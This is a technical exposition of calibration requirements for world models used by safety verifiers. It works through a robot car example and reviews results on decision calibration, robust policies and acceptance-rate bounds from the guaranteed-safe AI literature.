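# Calibrating predictions for the decisions of a verifier or controller

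## Calibrated predictions, safety specifications and verifiers

A probabilistic forecast is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers took it up because neural networks often give overconfident probabilities. Calibration matters a great deal when a procedure acts on a probability without human review. For example, a safety check that lets a machine carry out a plan whenever the predicted risk is low enough can be no more reliable than the risk prediction.

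Such a check uses only one probability from a predictive model that may forecast positions, speeds and whole camera images. This raises the questions of whether the model must be calibrated for everything it forecasts or only for the events that the check concerns, and whether the narrower requirement is easier to meet. The answers depend on what "calibrated" and "easier" mean, and the literature uses both in several senses.

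### A robot car and its verifier

A small robot car, for instance, uses a camera to drive itself round a track. Every few moments its controller proposes a plan for the next five seconds. A world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its environment, takes the recent images and the plan and returns probabilities for what will happen. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only three outcomes: the car stays on the track, leaves it on the inside of the bend, or leaves it on the outside. A verifier adds the two probabilities of leaving and allows the plan only if the sum is below 5%. Otherwise the car brakes. The specification event is the yes-or-no outcome that the verifier checks, which here is the car leaving the track within five seconds.

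The car is a simplified version of real experiments. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) poses almost the same problem: given an image, find the probability that a racing car stays within the track's bounds for the next five seconds. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use a window of recent images to predict the chance that the car will stay on the track for the next k frames. One of their designs compresses each image into a short vector, forecasts future vectors, and passes the forecast to an evaluator that classifies it as safe or unsafe. Another predicts the safety probability directly from the images. Both designs output a single number, and the calibration requirement applies to that number, not to the forecast images.

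Mao and colleagues predict safety and leave the controller alone. The veto comes from a different line of work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no variable H and study a verifier that turns down an action when its risk is too high. For an action a in state s, one way to compute the risk is

P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(H = 1 | s′), summed over next states s′.

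The world model gives the probability of each next state, and the specification gives the probability that the state counts as harmful. For the car, leaving the track is harmful and staying on it is not, so the sum is the two probabilities of leaving added together.

### Full calibration

Write f(x) for the distribution that the world model forecasts in situation x, where x includes both the images and the plan, and Y for the outcome. The model has full calibration, also known as distribution or canonical calibration, if

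P(Y = y | f(X) = q) = q(y)

for every outcome y and every distribution q that the model ever forecasts. In words: among all the cases that received the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Suppose the car's engineers ran 1,000 plans on a padded test track without a verifier, and the model gave only three different forecasts.

| Forecast: stays / inside / outside | Plans | Stayed | Left inside | Left outside | Predicted chance of leaving | Frequency of leaving |
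|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 500 | 490 | 5 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 90% / 2% / 8% | 300 | 270 | 6 | 24 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 | 40% | 40% |

This model is fully calibrated. Forecasts never match real data this exactly, so people measure the gap. For a single event, the usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between the forecast probability and the event's frequency among cases with that forecast. Mao and colleagues estimate it by sorting forecasts into bins, comparing the mean forecast with the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the differences, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

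The car left the track in 120 of the 1,000 runs, 31 times on the inside and 89 on the outside. A model that ignores the camera and always forecasts an 88% chance of staying on the track, 3.1% of leaving on the inside and 8.9% of leaving on the outside is also fully calibrated, because its one forecast matches the frequencies across all the runs. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses a forecast of this kind to separate calibration from accuracy. With a 5% limit, the verifier would reject every plan and the car would never move. With a 15% limit, it would allow every plan, including the 200 that go off the track 40% of the time.

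Accuracy here means how well the forecasts separate plans that end badly from plans that do not. A model can be calibrated without separating them at all, so the claim that calibration takes little computation means little unless something also preserves the model's accuracy. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) addresses this by correcting an existing predictor without increasing its squared error.

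### Losses and best responses

Comparing the two models by their consequences requires a loss function ℓ(y, a), which measures how bad it is to have taken action a when the outcome is y. Suppose the verifier can either allow or reject a plan, and the loss is 19 for allowing a plan that leaves the track, 1 for rejecting a plan that would have stayed on it, and 0 otherwise.

The best response to a forecast q is the action that minimises expected loss if the forecast is taken as true:

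best(q) = the action a with the smallest Σ q(y) · ℓ(y, a), summed over outcomes y.

If the forecast chance of leaving is r, allowing the plan has expected loss 19r and rejecting it has expected loss 1 − r. Allowing has the lower expected loss exactly when r is below 1/20, so the 5% limit and the 19-to-1 loss give the same rule. Every limit between 0 and 1 corresponds to some ratio of losses in this way, so a regulator who sets a limit implies a ratio even without stating one.

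With the model in the table, the best response is to allow the 500 plans forecast at 2% and reject the rest. Ten of the allowed plans leave the track, for a loss of 190, and 390 of the rejected plans would have been fine, for a loss of 390, so the total loss is 580. With the constant forecast, the best response is to reject everything, for a loss of 880. Because both models are calibrated, each total could be calculated correctly in advance from the model's own forecasts. The loss is 300 lower with the model in the table because its forecasts are more accurate.

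Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate the appeal of full calibration with a hospital that buys predictions of skin disease from an outside company. The company does not know the hospital's treatments or the losses associated with them. If the predictions are fully calibrated, the hospital can still work out the true average loss of each treatment among patients with a given forecast, for any loss function. Their alternative, decision calibration, requires predicted and true expected loss to agree only for a stated class of losses and decision rules.

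Simeone proves that the best response to a fully calibrated forecast is optimal among rules that use only the forecast. This guarantee holds only on average over the situations that share the forecast, so a safety engineer can't rely on it for a particular corner on a particular lap.

### Weighted calibration

Full calibration of the event probability checks every value of the forecast separately. Most of the weaker notions come from checking less, and weighted calibration puts them in one formula. Let r(x) be the predicted chance of leaving the track, and let B be 1 if the car leaves and 0 if it stays. Choose a set W of weight functions and a tolerance α. The prediction passes if, for every w in W,

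| E[ w(r(X)) · (B − r(X)) ] | ≤ α.

The formula multiplies each prediction error by a weight that depends only on the forecast. The weighted errors must average to nearly zero for every weight function in the set. When the forecast is a whole distribution, each outcome has its own weight and its own error, and the formula sums their products before averaging.

The errors that the test can detect depend on W. With the single weight w = 1, the test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. Suppose the 500 plans forecast at 2% had left the track 20 times instead of 10, and the 300 plans forecast at 10% had left it 20 times instead of 30. The overall frequency would still be 12%, and the test would detect no error. A weight that equals 1 when the forecast is below 5% and 0 otherwise selects only the plans that the verifier allows, and gives an average error of 10 in 1,000,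 or 0.01. If W contains all weight functions between −1 and 1, the largest error equals the expected calibration error, and a tolerance of zero means full calibration of the event.

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) use the indicators of all intervals of forecasts as weights and call the largest resulting error the cutoff calibration error. This error is an average over all plans, so they divide it by the share of plans allowed to get the error among the allowed plans. Here the error is 0.01 and half the plans are allowed, so the risk among them is 2 percentage points higher than forecast. If the verifier allowed only one plan in a hundred, an error of 0.01 could mean that every allowed plan goes off the track.

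One might hope to get the event right by calibrating its parts, here the chance of leaving on the inside and the chance of leaving on the outside. That does not work. Take four equally common groups of plans:

| Forecast inside | Forecast outside | Forecast of leaving | True inside | True outside | True chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
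| 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

When the model forecasts a 10% chance of leaving the track on the inside, the car does so 10% of the time on average. The same holds for forecasts of 30%, and for leaving on the outside. Yet plans with a forecast of 20% for leaving the track on either side are twice as dangerous as plans with a forecast of 40%. Gopalan and colleagues point out this weakness in class-wise calibration, a widely used standard that checks each outcome's probability separately. In their example, an image classifier's probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated, but its probability for "cat or dog" is far off. (With only three outcomes, also checking "stays on the track" would expose the fault, but if there are several ways of staying on, checking each one might not.) Their remedy is to put the weights on the combined event,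 so that the sum of the probabilities must be calibrated. A specification event, such as leaving the track, is a combined event of this kind.

### Multicalibration

Weights that depend only on the forecast cannot detect errors that differ between situations with the same forecast. Suppose 100 of the 500 plans forecast at 2% took place on a wet track, and all ten departures were among those 100. The forecast is calibrated, but the risk on a wet track is 10%, twice the limit, and the verifier still allows those plans.

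Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen collection C of groups. It requires

E[ c(X) · (B − v) | r(X) = v ] ≈ 0

for every forecast value v and every c in C, where c(x) is 1 if situation x belongs to the group and 0 if not. In words: the forecast must be calibrated within each group, and the groups may overlap, so that "wet track", "left-hand bend" and "worn tyres" can all be on the list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the notion to prevent unfair treatment. Their worry was a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. That is calibrated across the group and wrong for its creditworthy members.

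The groups have to be recognisable from the data available at the time of the forecast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities, one with an 80% chance of rain each day and one with 20%. Correct forecasts still give an 80% chance of rain on the days that turn out sunny in the rainy city, because nobody could have picked those days out beforehand. Likewise, one can ask for calibration on wet tracks, which the camera can detect, but not on laps during which a tyre will burst.

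Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, combine groups and weights in one condition:

| E[ c(X) · w(r(X)) · (B − r(X)) ] | ≤ α for every c in C and every w in W.

If C contains only the group of all situations, this is weighted calibration. If W contains only the constant weight 1, it is multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average risk be right in each group. A wide range of requirements lies between these two, and a verifier's designer has to choose one.

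### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in AI systems whose failures would be serious. They propose giving such systems quantitative guarantees, using three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces an auditable certificate. The paper traces this arrangement back to GPS, a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

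Their formal definition closely fits the car example. A policy chooses an action based on past observations and actions. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, here the probability of leaving the track, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number lies in a permitted set, here everything below 5%. Unlike in the car example, the world model may return a set of distributions when nobody can defend a single one. The calibration formulas above compare one forecast with one frequency, so they do not directly apply to such a set. Specifications can also be long. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a "rulebook" of many ranked rules for an autonomous vehicle, so calibrating to what the specification checks could mean calibrating to a great many events.

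The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is publicly funding this approach through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems. ARIA's *funded projects* include work on certificates that show a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, and that a computer can check efficiently.

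Such a certificate holds relative to the world model, so the guarantee can fail in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the car's model takes ten steps a second, five seconds is 50 steps, and an error rate of one in a thousand per step gives 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Model error alone then uses up nearly the whole 5% allowance, leaving almost none for risk from the plan itself. But the bound treats all errors alike, so a wrong forecast of the shadows on the grass counts as much as a wrong forecast of the car's grip.

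Three of the paper's statements on that point favour a narrower standard. The world model need not be a "complete" model of the world. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, "conservatively overapproximate" them, which means erring towards including too much danger. These are design principles in a position paper, not theorems, and they do not mention calibration. They also narrow the task less than they seem to, because a model may need to represent a good deal to get one probability right. For example, whether the car stays on the track depends on speed, grip, steering and the shape of the next bend.

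A conservative risk forecast can also be useful to a verifier without being calibrated. A model that forecasts 4% where the true frequency is 2% is miscalibrated, but a verifier with a 5% limit reaches the same verdict. If the margin grows until the forecast is 6%, the forecast exceeds the limit and the car stops moving. Bengio and colleagues deliberately use an upper bound on risk. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so the highest risk that any member predicts is an upper bound on the true risk. Their method weights each theory by its plausibility, and the resulting bounds hold only with some probability.

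### Two meanings of "cheaper than full calibration"

The claim that calibrating to the specification event is cheaper than full calibration can refer to either of two comparisons.

Calibrating the model's whole outcome distribution is a stricter requirement than the verdicts need. Suppose the car's model confuses inside and outside, and forecasts 60% / 30% / 10% where the truth is 60% / 10% / 30%. It is not fully calibrated, but the chance of leaving is still 40% and no verdict changes. Checking full calibration means checking every distribution the model might give. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible distributions over three outcomes and 92,378 over ten, while the chance of a single event has 11 possible values however many outcomes there are. Because of this growth, Zhao and colleagues describe the data needed for full calibration as prohibitive. Gopalan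 and colleagues prove that, for multi-class calibration, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Calibrating for the verifier's decision also requires less than fully calibrating the event probability, regardless of the number of outcomes. Suppose the plans forecast at 10% really left the track 30% of the time, and the plans forecast at 40% left it 10% of the time. The event probability would be badly miscalibrated, but a verifier with a 5% limit would still be right to reject all of them. Rossellini and colleagues make the same observation about doctors, who rarely need to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk but must know whether a patient is above the threshold for treatment. The advantage they seek is a calibration error that can be estimated from data. When forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, almost no two cases share a forecast, and in general no amount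 of ordinary data gives a reliable estimate of the expected calibration error. The cutoff error can be estimated, but its guarantee is weaker because it protects a decision maker against missing a better rule only among rules that respond to rising risk in a consistent direction. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure that removes this restriction and can still be estimated from data.

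## Proofs that calibration for specified decisions makes those decisions reliable

Anyone who acts on forecasts as if they were true runs two risks. The loss may be larger than the forecasts implied, or another way of using the same forecasts may have done better. Full calibration removes both risks for every loss function. For a single yes-or-no event, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". Decision calibration keeps a version of each guarantee for a stated class of losses.

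### The definition and its two consequences

Let L be a class of loss functions, and let a decision rule δ be any function that turns a forecast into an action. Zhao and colleagues call a predictor f decision calibrated for L and a set of rules if, for every loss ℓ in L and every rule δ in the set that chooses among the same actions,

E[ ℓ(Ŷ, δ(f(X))) ] = E[ ℓ(Y, δ(f(X))) ].

Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn at random from the forecast f(X). The left side is the rule's average loss according to the forecasts, which anyone can compute before the outcomes are known. The right side is the rule's actual average loss. Unless stated otherwise, the set of rules contains the best responses to the losses in L.

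The definition pairs every loss with every rule, including rules that are best responses to other losses. Suppose two regulators use the car's model, one with a 5% limit on the chance of leaving the track and one with a 50% limit. The model must correctly predict each regulator's average loss under both the 5% rule and the 50% rule, which makes four equations. In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a weaker condition, decision outcome indistinguishability, which tests each loss only under its own best response and so would impose two equations here.

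Pairing a loss with its own best response gives the first consequence, accurate loss estimation: a decision maker who follows the forecasts knows the average loss in advance. The other pairs give the second consequence, no regret. Write best for the best response to ℓ, and δ′ for the best response to any other loss in L. Then

true loss of best = predicted loss of best ≤ predicted loss of δ′ = true loss of δ′,

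where every term uses the loss ℓ. Both equalities come straight from the definition. The inequality holds because the best response minimises the predicted loss for each forecast separately, and therefore on average.

This argument compares the best response only with rules that are optimal for some loss in L. If L contains a single loss, the best response is compared only with itself, and the no-regret guarantee is trivial. With more losses, the comparison can still leave out a better rule. Of the 1,000 test-track plans in the earlier example, 500 have a forecast risk of 2%, 300 have 10% and 200 have 40%. Suppose the vehicle leaves the track on 10 of the 2% plans, as forecast, but on 105 of the 10% plans instead of 30, and on 5 of the 40% plans instead of 80.

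The 5% rule allows 500 plans, of which 10 leave the track, and rejects 500, of which 110 would have left it. Both departure counts match the forecasts. The 50% rule allows all 1,000 plans, and the total of 120 departures also matches. All four equations hold, so the model is decision calibrated for both regulators, and the first regulator's loss is the predicted 580. But a rule that allowed the 2% and 40% plans and rejected the 10% plans would have a loss of 480. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule, because no loss for allowing or rejecting plans makes it a best response to allow low and high risks but reject those in between.

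### Older kinds of calibration as special cases

Different choices of L turn decision calibration into three older requirements, as Zhao and colleagues prove. Each requirement supports a particular range of decisions.

| Requirement | Equivalent to decision calibration for |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | naming the most likely class or answering "I don't know" |
| Class-wise calibration | answering yes or no about one class, or abstaining |
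| Full calibration | every decision |

Confidence calibration concerns only the highest probability in each forecast. For example, the top class must be correct in 90% of the cases where a classifier gives it a probability of 90%. The matching decision maker names a class or answers "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and β, between 0 and 1, for "I don't know". Naming the top class has an expected loss of 1 minus its probability, so the best response is to name it when its probability exceeds 1 − β and to abstain otherwise.

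Suppose a classifier of skin diseases gives its top class a probability of 90% on 400 images and 70% on another 600. A wrong name has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of β = 0.2, so the decision maker names a disease for the 400 images and abstains on the rest. The predicted loss is 160, with 40 from wrong names and 120 from abstentions. If 80 of the 400 names are wrong, the true loss is 200, which is 40 more than predicted. The abstentions add nothing to this gap because their loss is the same whatever the disease is, so the gap measures only the classifier's overconfidence on images above the 80% threshold.

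With β = 0.4, the threshold falls to 60% and the gap is calculated over both groups of images. If the gap is zero at both thresholds, the classifier's confidence must also be right for the 600 images at 70%, because only those images differ between the two calculations. Varying β over its whole range isolates each confidence level in the same way. Conversely, if the classifier is right at every confidence level, the gap is zero for every β, so the two conditions are equivalent.

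Confidence calibration guarantees very little for other kinds of decisions. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% to "harmless mole" and 1% to melanoma in a group of cases, with the rest spread over other diseases. If 90% of these cases are harmless moles and the other 10% are all melanoma, the classifier can still be confidence calibrated, but a doctor who orders a biopsy only when the predicted risk of melanoma exceeds 5% would miss every melanoma in the group.

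The proof for class-wise calibration is similar. The decision maker answers yes when the probability of one class is above an upper threshold, answers no when it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. Changing the losses moves both thresholds. But each loss in this family concerns only one class, so class-wise calibration does not guarantee reliable decisions for a verifier that adds the probabilities of leaving on either side.

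For full calibration, Zhao and colleagues use a decision whose action is to report a probability distribution, with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The best response is to report the forecast itself, so this rule takes a different action for every forecast. The class of all losses also contains a loss that charges for one outcome after one particular report and for nothing else. Pairing that loss with the reporting rule forces the outcome's frequency to be right among the cases with that forecast. (If the forecasts vary continuously, the same argument applies to small regions of forecasts.)

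### Collapsing the forecasts to one per action

Most decision makers choose from a short list of actions, so Zhao and colleagues concentrate on the class of all losses with K actions. If no error is tolerated, calibrating for this class is as demanding as full calibration. In the car example, the losses for allowing and rejecting with every possible limit already require full calibration of the event probability, because two neighbouring limits lead to different actions only for the forecasts between them. Calibrating for the class becomes less demanding when some error is tolerated, because small errors scattered over thousands of different forecasts then matter only if they add up within one of the K groups into which a loss divides the forecasts.

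For one fixed loss, those K groups are also all that the decision maker needs. The construction takes every situation with the same best response and replaces its forecast by the group's average forecast:

f_ℓ(x) = average of f(X) over all situations whose best response is the same as in x.

With the 5% limit, the car's model ends up with only two distinct forecasts. The 500 allowed plans keep their forecast of 98% for staying on the track, 1% for leaving on the inside and 1% for leaving on the outside. The 500 rejected plans all receive the average of their old forecasts, which is 78%, 5.2% and 16.8%.

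No decision changes. An action's expected loss is the sum of its losses weighted by the forecast probabilities, so if rejecting is the better action for each forecast in a group, it is also better for their average. Here the rejected plans have an average risk of 22%, well above the limit.

The new model is also fully calibrated if the average forecast in each group matches the outcomes in that group. Decision calibration for all losses with K actions ensures this. The class includes the two-action loss that equals 1 if the verifier rejects a plan that would have left the track on the outside, and 0 otherwise. When the verifier follows the 5% rule, decision calibration for this loss means that the forecast number of outside departures among rejected plans equals the real number. Repeating this for each action and each outcome shows that the average forecast matches the whole distribution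 of outcomes in each group.

Only these group averages matter for a single known loss, so individual forecasts can be wrong as long as their average within each group is right. In the earlier example, the forecasts of 10% and 40% were both badly wrong, but 110 of the 500 rejected plans would have left the track, which is exactly the 22% that the collapsed model forecasts. The collapsed model's chance of leaving is therefore fully calibrated, although the original model's is not.

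However, each loss needs its own collapsed model. Suppose the original forecasts are all correct, and a regulator with a 15% limit receives the model collapsed for the 5% limit. This regulator should allow the 300 plans with a 10% risk, but the collapsed model gives them a forecast of 22%, so the verifier rejects them. A 15% limit corresponds to a loss of 17/3 for each departure and 1 for each needless rejection. Rejecting the 300 plans therefore gives a loss of 270, whereas allowing them would give a loss of 170. A forecaster with several customers should supply the detailed model and let each customer collapse it.

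### The worst case under a partial guarantee

The no-regret guarantee concerns actual outcomes but covers only a restricted set of competing rules. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) compare the best response with every rule that uses the forecast, and judge each rule by its worst case.

They start from a forecaster who guarantees weighted calibration with zero tolerance, using a set H of test functions h as the weights. The weighted errors must average to zero for each outcome separately. The decision maker knows the forecasts and the guarantee but not the truth. A possible truth is a function q that assigns to each forecast v the real average outcome q(v) among the cases with that forecast. Let Q be the set of all such functions that satisfy the guarantee. Kiyani and colleagues call them candidate realities. The robust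 policy is the rule with the smallest average loss in the worst reality in Q. (They write in terms of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed.)

If H contains every function, Q contains only the reality in which all forecasts are right, and the robust policy is the best response. If H is empty, the forecasts aren't guaranteed to carry any information. The car's verifier should then reject every plan, because allowing one could lead to a loss of 19, while rejecting one leads to a loss of at most 1.

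Kiyani and colleagues find that all of the robust policy's extra caution disappears once the forecasts pass one test for each action. The test for action a equals 1 on the forecasts for which a is the best response and 0 on all others. The car's verifier has two tests, which require the average forecast to be right both among the allowed plans and among the rejected ones. If the forecasts pass the test for every action, the best response is a robust policy, and it remains one if they pass further tests.

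For the car, the two tests fix the number of departures at 10 among the allowed plans and 110 among the rejected ones. The loss of the 5% rule depends only on these two numbers, so it is 580 in every reality in Q. Q includes the reality in which every forecast is right, and in that reality no rule has a lower loss than the best response, which is the 5% rule. Any other rule therefore has a worst-case loss of at least 580.

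| Rule | Loss if all forecasts are right | Loss if the 10% plans leave 105 times and the 40% plans 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Allow plans below 5% (best response) | 580 | 580 |
| Allow the 2% and 40% plans | 1,980 | 480 |
| Reject everything | 880 | 880 |

The general proof has the same two steps. The best response takes a constant action within each group, so its average loss depends only on the group averages, which the tests fix. For the same reason, if one model passes the tests for several decision makers' decisions together, following its forecasts is a robust policy for each of them.

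The m tests are older than this theorem. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) requires that, for each action, predictions be unbiased over the occasions when the decision maker takes that action. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) uses the same form. Noarov and colleagues show that such predictions prevent swap regret, meaning that the decision maker could not have done better in hindsight by replacing one action with another every time it was taken, for instance by rejecting everything the verifier allowed. But a swap has to treat all the rejected plans alike, so a guarantee against swap regret doesn't rule out that it would have been better to allow the 40% plans while still rejecting the 10% plans.

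Kiyani and colleagues cover such rules, so their result is stronger in that sense. Another rule can still do better than the best response in the actual world, as one does by 100 in the last column of the table. But Kiyani and colleagues prove that nobody who knows only the forecasts and the guarantee can adopt that other rule without risking a loss of 1,980.

They also describe decision calibration as a minimal threshold for this result, but Preciado (2026) shows in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* that a weaker condition is enough. The only fact the proof needs about the best response is that its true average loss equals its predicted average loss. This condition, the accurate loss estimation of Zhao and colleagues, is a single equation however many actions there are.

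A rule can satisfy this weaker condition, and so be minimax optimal (have the best worst case), yet still fail as a safety check. Suppose 30 of the 500 allowed plans leave the track instead of 10, and 490 of the 500 rejected plans would have left it instead of 110. The departures add 570 to the loss and the 10 needless rejections add 10, which again makes 580, as predicted. The single equation holds, so the 5% rule is minimax optimal. But 6% of the plans it allows leave the track, which is above the limit, and rejecting everything would have given a loss of only 480. The predictions were overconfident about the allowed plans, but the extra loss was offset by fewer needless rejections than predicted. The two separate tests are stronger than the worst-case theorem requires, but a verifier has good reason to want them because they exclude this case by fixing the departures among allowed plans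 at 10.

Real forecasts pass the tests only approximately. If each test has a tolerance of ε, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best response is within m · S · ε of the best worst-case value. Here m is the number of actions, and S is the largest rate at which any action's expected loss changes with the forecast. For the car, m is 2 and S is 19, so a tolerance of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.038 per plan. Over 1,000 plans the bound is 38, compared with a total loss of 580. A tolerance of 0.01 raises it to 380. The worse a failure is relative to a needless stop, the smaller the tolerance has to be for the theorem to be useful.

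### Acting on a weaker guarantee

A decision maker who can't get forecasts that pass these tests can still use whatever guarantee exists. Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute a pessimistic belief for each forecast and respond to that instead. Let val(p) be the utility of the best action if p is the truth. For a forecast v, the pessimistic belief is the p that minimises

val(p) + p · s(v), where s(v) = λ₁h₁(v) + … + λₖhₖ(v).

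The first term moves the belief towards the least favourable truth. The second limits this movement so that, over all forecasts together, the beliefs still satisfy the guarantee. The multipliers λ come from a separate optimisation that standard methods can solve.

Preciado points out that this recipe can fail when actions tie. If the car's verifier has no guarantee at all, the worst belief is a risk of exactly 5%, at which allowing and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.95. Both are therefore best responses, but a verifier that broke the tie by allowing every plan could lose 19 on each one. Rejecting every plan loses at most 1 on each, but a verifier that may act at random can do slightly better by rejecting with a probability of 95%, which has an expected loss of 0.95 whatever the true risk is. Preciado proves that the recipe is sound when the best response to the worst belief is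 unique, and that otherwise one has to choose carefully among the tied actions, sometimes at random. The theorem about one test per action avoids this problem because its proof doesn't use the recipe.

For some common guarantees the calculation is easy. Engineers often sort forecasts into bins and correct the average in each bin. The robust policy is then to respond to the bin's average and ignore differences within the bin. Where the bin edges fall matters a great deal:

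- With a single bin, the car's average risk is 12%, so the verifier rejects everything.
- With an edge at 15%, the lower bin mixes the 2% and 10% plans. Its average is 5%, which is not below the limit, so the verifier still rejects everything.
- With an edge at 5%, the averages are 2% and 22%, and the verifier makes the same decisions as the best response.

In the last case, the bins are the two decision tests. An engineer who knows the limit can therefore get the theorem's full guarantee from an ordinary binning method by placing one bin edge at that limit.

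Another guarantee comes free with a common way of training. When a neural network with a linear last layer reaches a point at which small changes to that layer no longer reduce its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts:

E[ f(X) · (Y − f(X)) ] = 0.

Kiyani and colleagues call this self-orthogonality and derive a robust policy from it, which they test on staffing and investment decisions. Self-orthogonality is much less useful to a verifier with a low limit. The equation weights each error by the forecast, so an error on a 2% plan counts a twentieth as much as an error on a 40% plan. If all 500 allowed plans left the track, 490 more than forecast, the equation would still balance if about 25 fewer of the 40% plans left the track than forecast. A robust verifier that relied on this guarantee alone, without randomizing its decisions, would have to reject every plan, even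 if the forecasts were perfect.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

Like the guarantee of full calibration, all of these results hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that the forecaster can give a guarantee to a hospital that treats many patients, but the hospital can't extend it to any individual patient. Even without individual guarantees, the hospital can estimate its average loss on patients whose outcomes it will never learn, because the predicted loss is accurate on average.

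The proofs also need the expected loss to be linear in the forecast, because they replace many forecasts with their average. The expected loss is linear for every loss function when the forecast lists the probabilities of a finite set of outcomes, as in the car example. It can be nonlinear when the forecast is a single summary number. Suppose a model forecasts the car's average position as 0 metres from the centre line, and the car ends up 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right otherwise. The forecast is correct about the average, but if the track extends only 2 metres to each side, the car leaves it every time.

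Forecasting more quantities can fix this. In Preciado's example, the controller penalizes squared deviations, and it is enough to forecast the averages of the disturbance and its square. Tang and colleagues note that for other nonlinear losses, the number of extra quantities can grow exponentially.

Finally, the proofs assume that the decision rules use only the forecast and that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. Controllers usually violate both conditions, because they also have information about the speed, the position and the recent past. Preciado's example of what can go wrong can be adapted to a car in a crosswind. Suppose the model always forecasts a 50% chance of wind from the left, but the true chance is 60% on the north straight and 40% on the south straight. If the car spends equal time on each, the forecast is right on average, and no test based on the forecast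 alone can find a fault because the forecast never varies. Now suppose the car's plan is harmed by wind from the left on the north straight and by wind from the right on the south straight. The harmful wind blows 60% of the time on both straights, not 50% as forecast, so every plan does worse than predicted.

Preciado's remedy multiplies each forecast error by how much the outcome matters to the chosen plan in the current situation, and requires those products to average to zero. Calibrating separately on each straight would also work. For rules that use the full input, Zhao and colleagues defer to multicalibration, and they expect strong results to be much harder to obtain when the inputs are as complex as medical images.

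Even when these conditions hold, a calibrated forecast may be far less useful than a better-informed one. In an example adapted from Preciado, a controller chooses a steering correction a for a gust of strength p, both between −1 and 1, and the utility is a·p − a²/2. If gusts of +1 and −1 are equally common and the model always forecasts 0, the forecast is right on average, the best correction given that forecast is 0, and the utility is 0 as predicted. A controller that could sense each gust would gain 1/2 every time. Preciado bounds this gap by a multiple of the average squared forecast error, but only for controllers whose plans and utilities change smoothly with the forecast. The bound doesn't cover the car's verifier, which switches abruptly from allowing a plan to rejecting it at 5%. If its forecast is just under the limit and the true risk is higher, the loss from allowing the plan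 instead of rejecting it is 20 times the error.

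## What a verifier's accept-or-reject decision requires of a world model

Decision calibration concerns average loss, but a safety engineer usually has to control the fraction of accepted plans that violate the specification. This fraction can rise while the verifier's average loss stays at its target, as long as the verifier rejects fewer harmless plans. Limiting the fraction therefore requires a separate condition on the world model. For a fixed controller and distribution of situations, that condition is a single inequality.

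### The acceptance bound

Let Z be 1 if a case violates the specification and 0 if it does not. Let p be the risk that the world model predicts, and let A be the set of cases that the verifier accepts because p is at most t. Write 1[A] for the quantity that equals 1 in accepted cases and 0 in rejected ones. The condition is

E[ 1[A] · (Z − p) ] ≤ e.

The average of Z − p over all cases, with rejected cases counted as zero, must not exceed e. This is weighted calibration with a single weight, except that only overconfidence counts as an error, so a model that overestimates the risk of accepted plans easily meets the requirement.

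No accepted forecast exceeds t, so

E[ 1[A] · Z ] ≤ E[ 1[A] · p ] + e ≤ t · P(A) + e.

The left side is the share of all cases that the verifier accepts and that then violate the specification. Dividing by the share accepted gives the violation rate among accepted cases:

P(Z = 1 | A) ≤ t + e / P(A).

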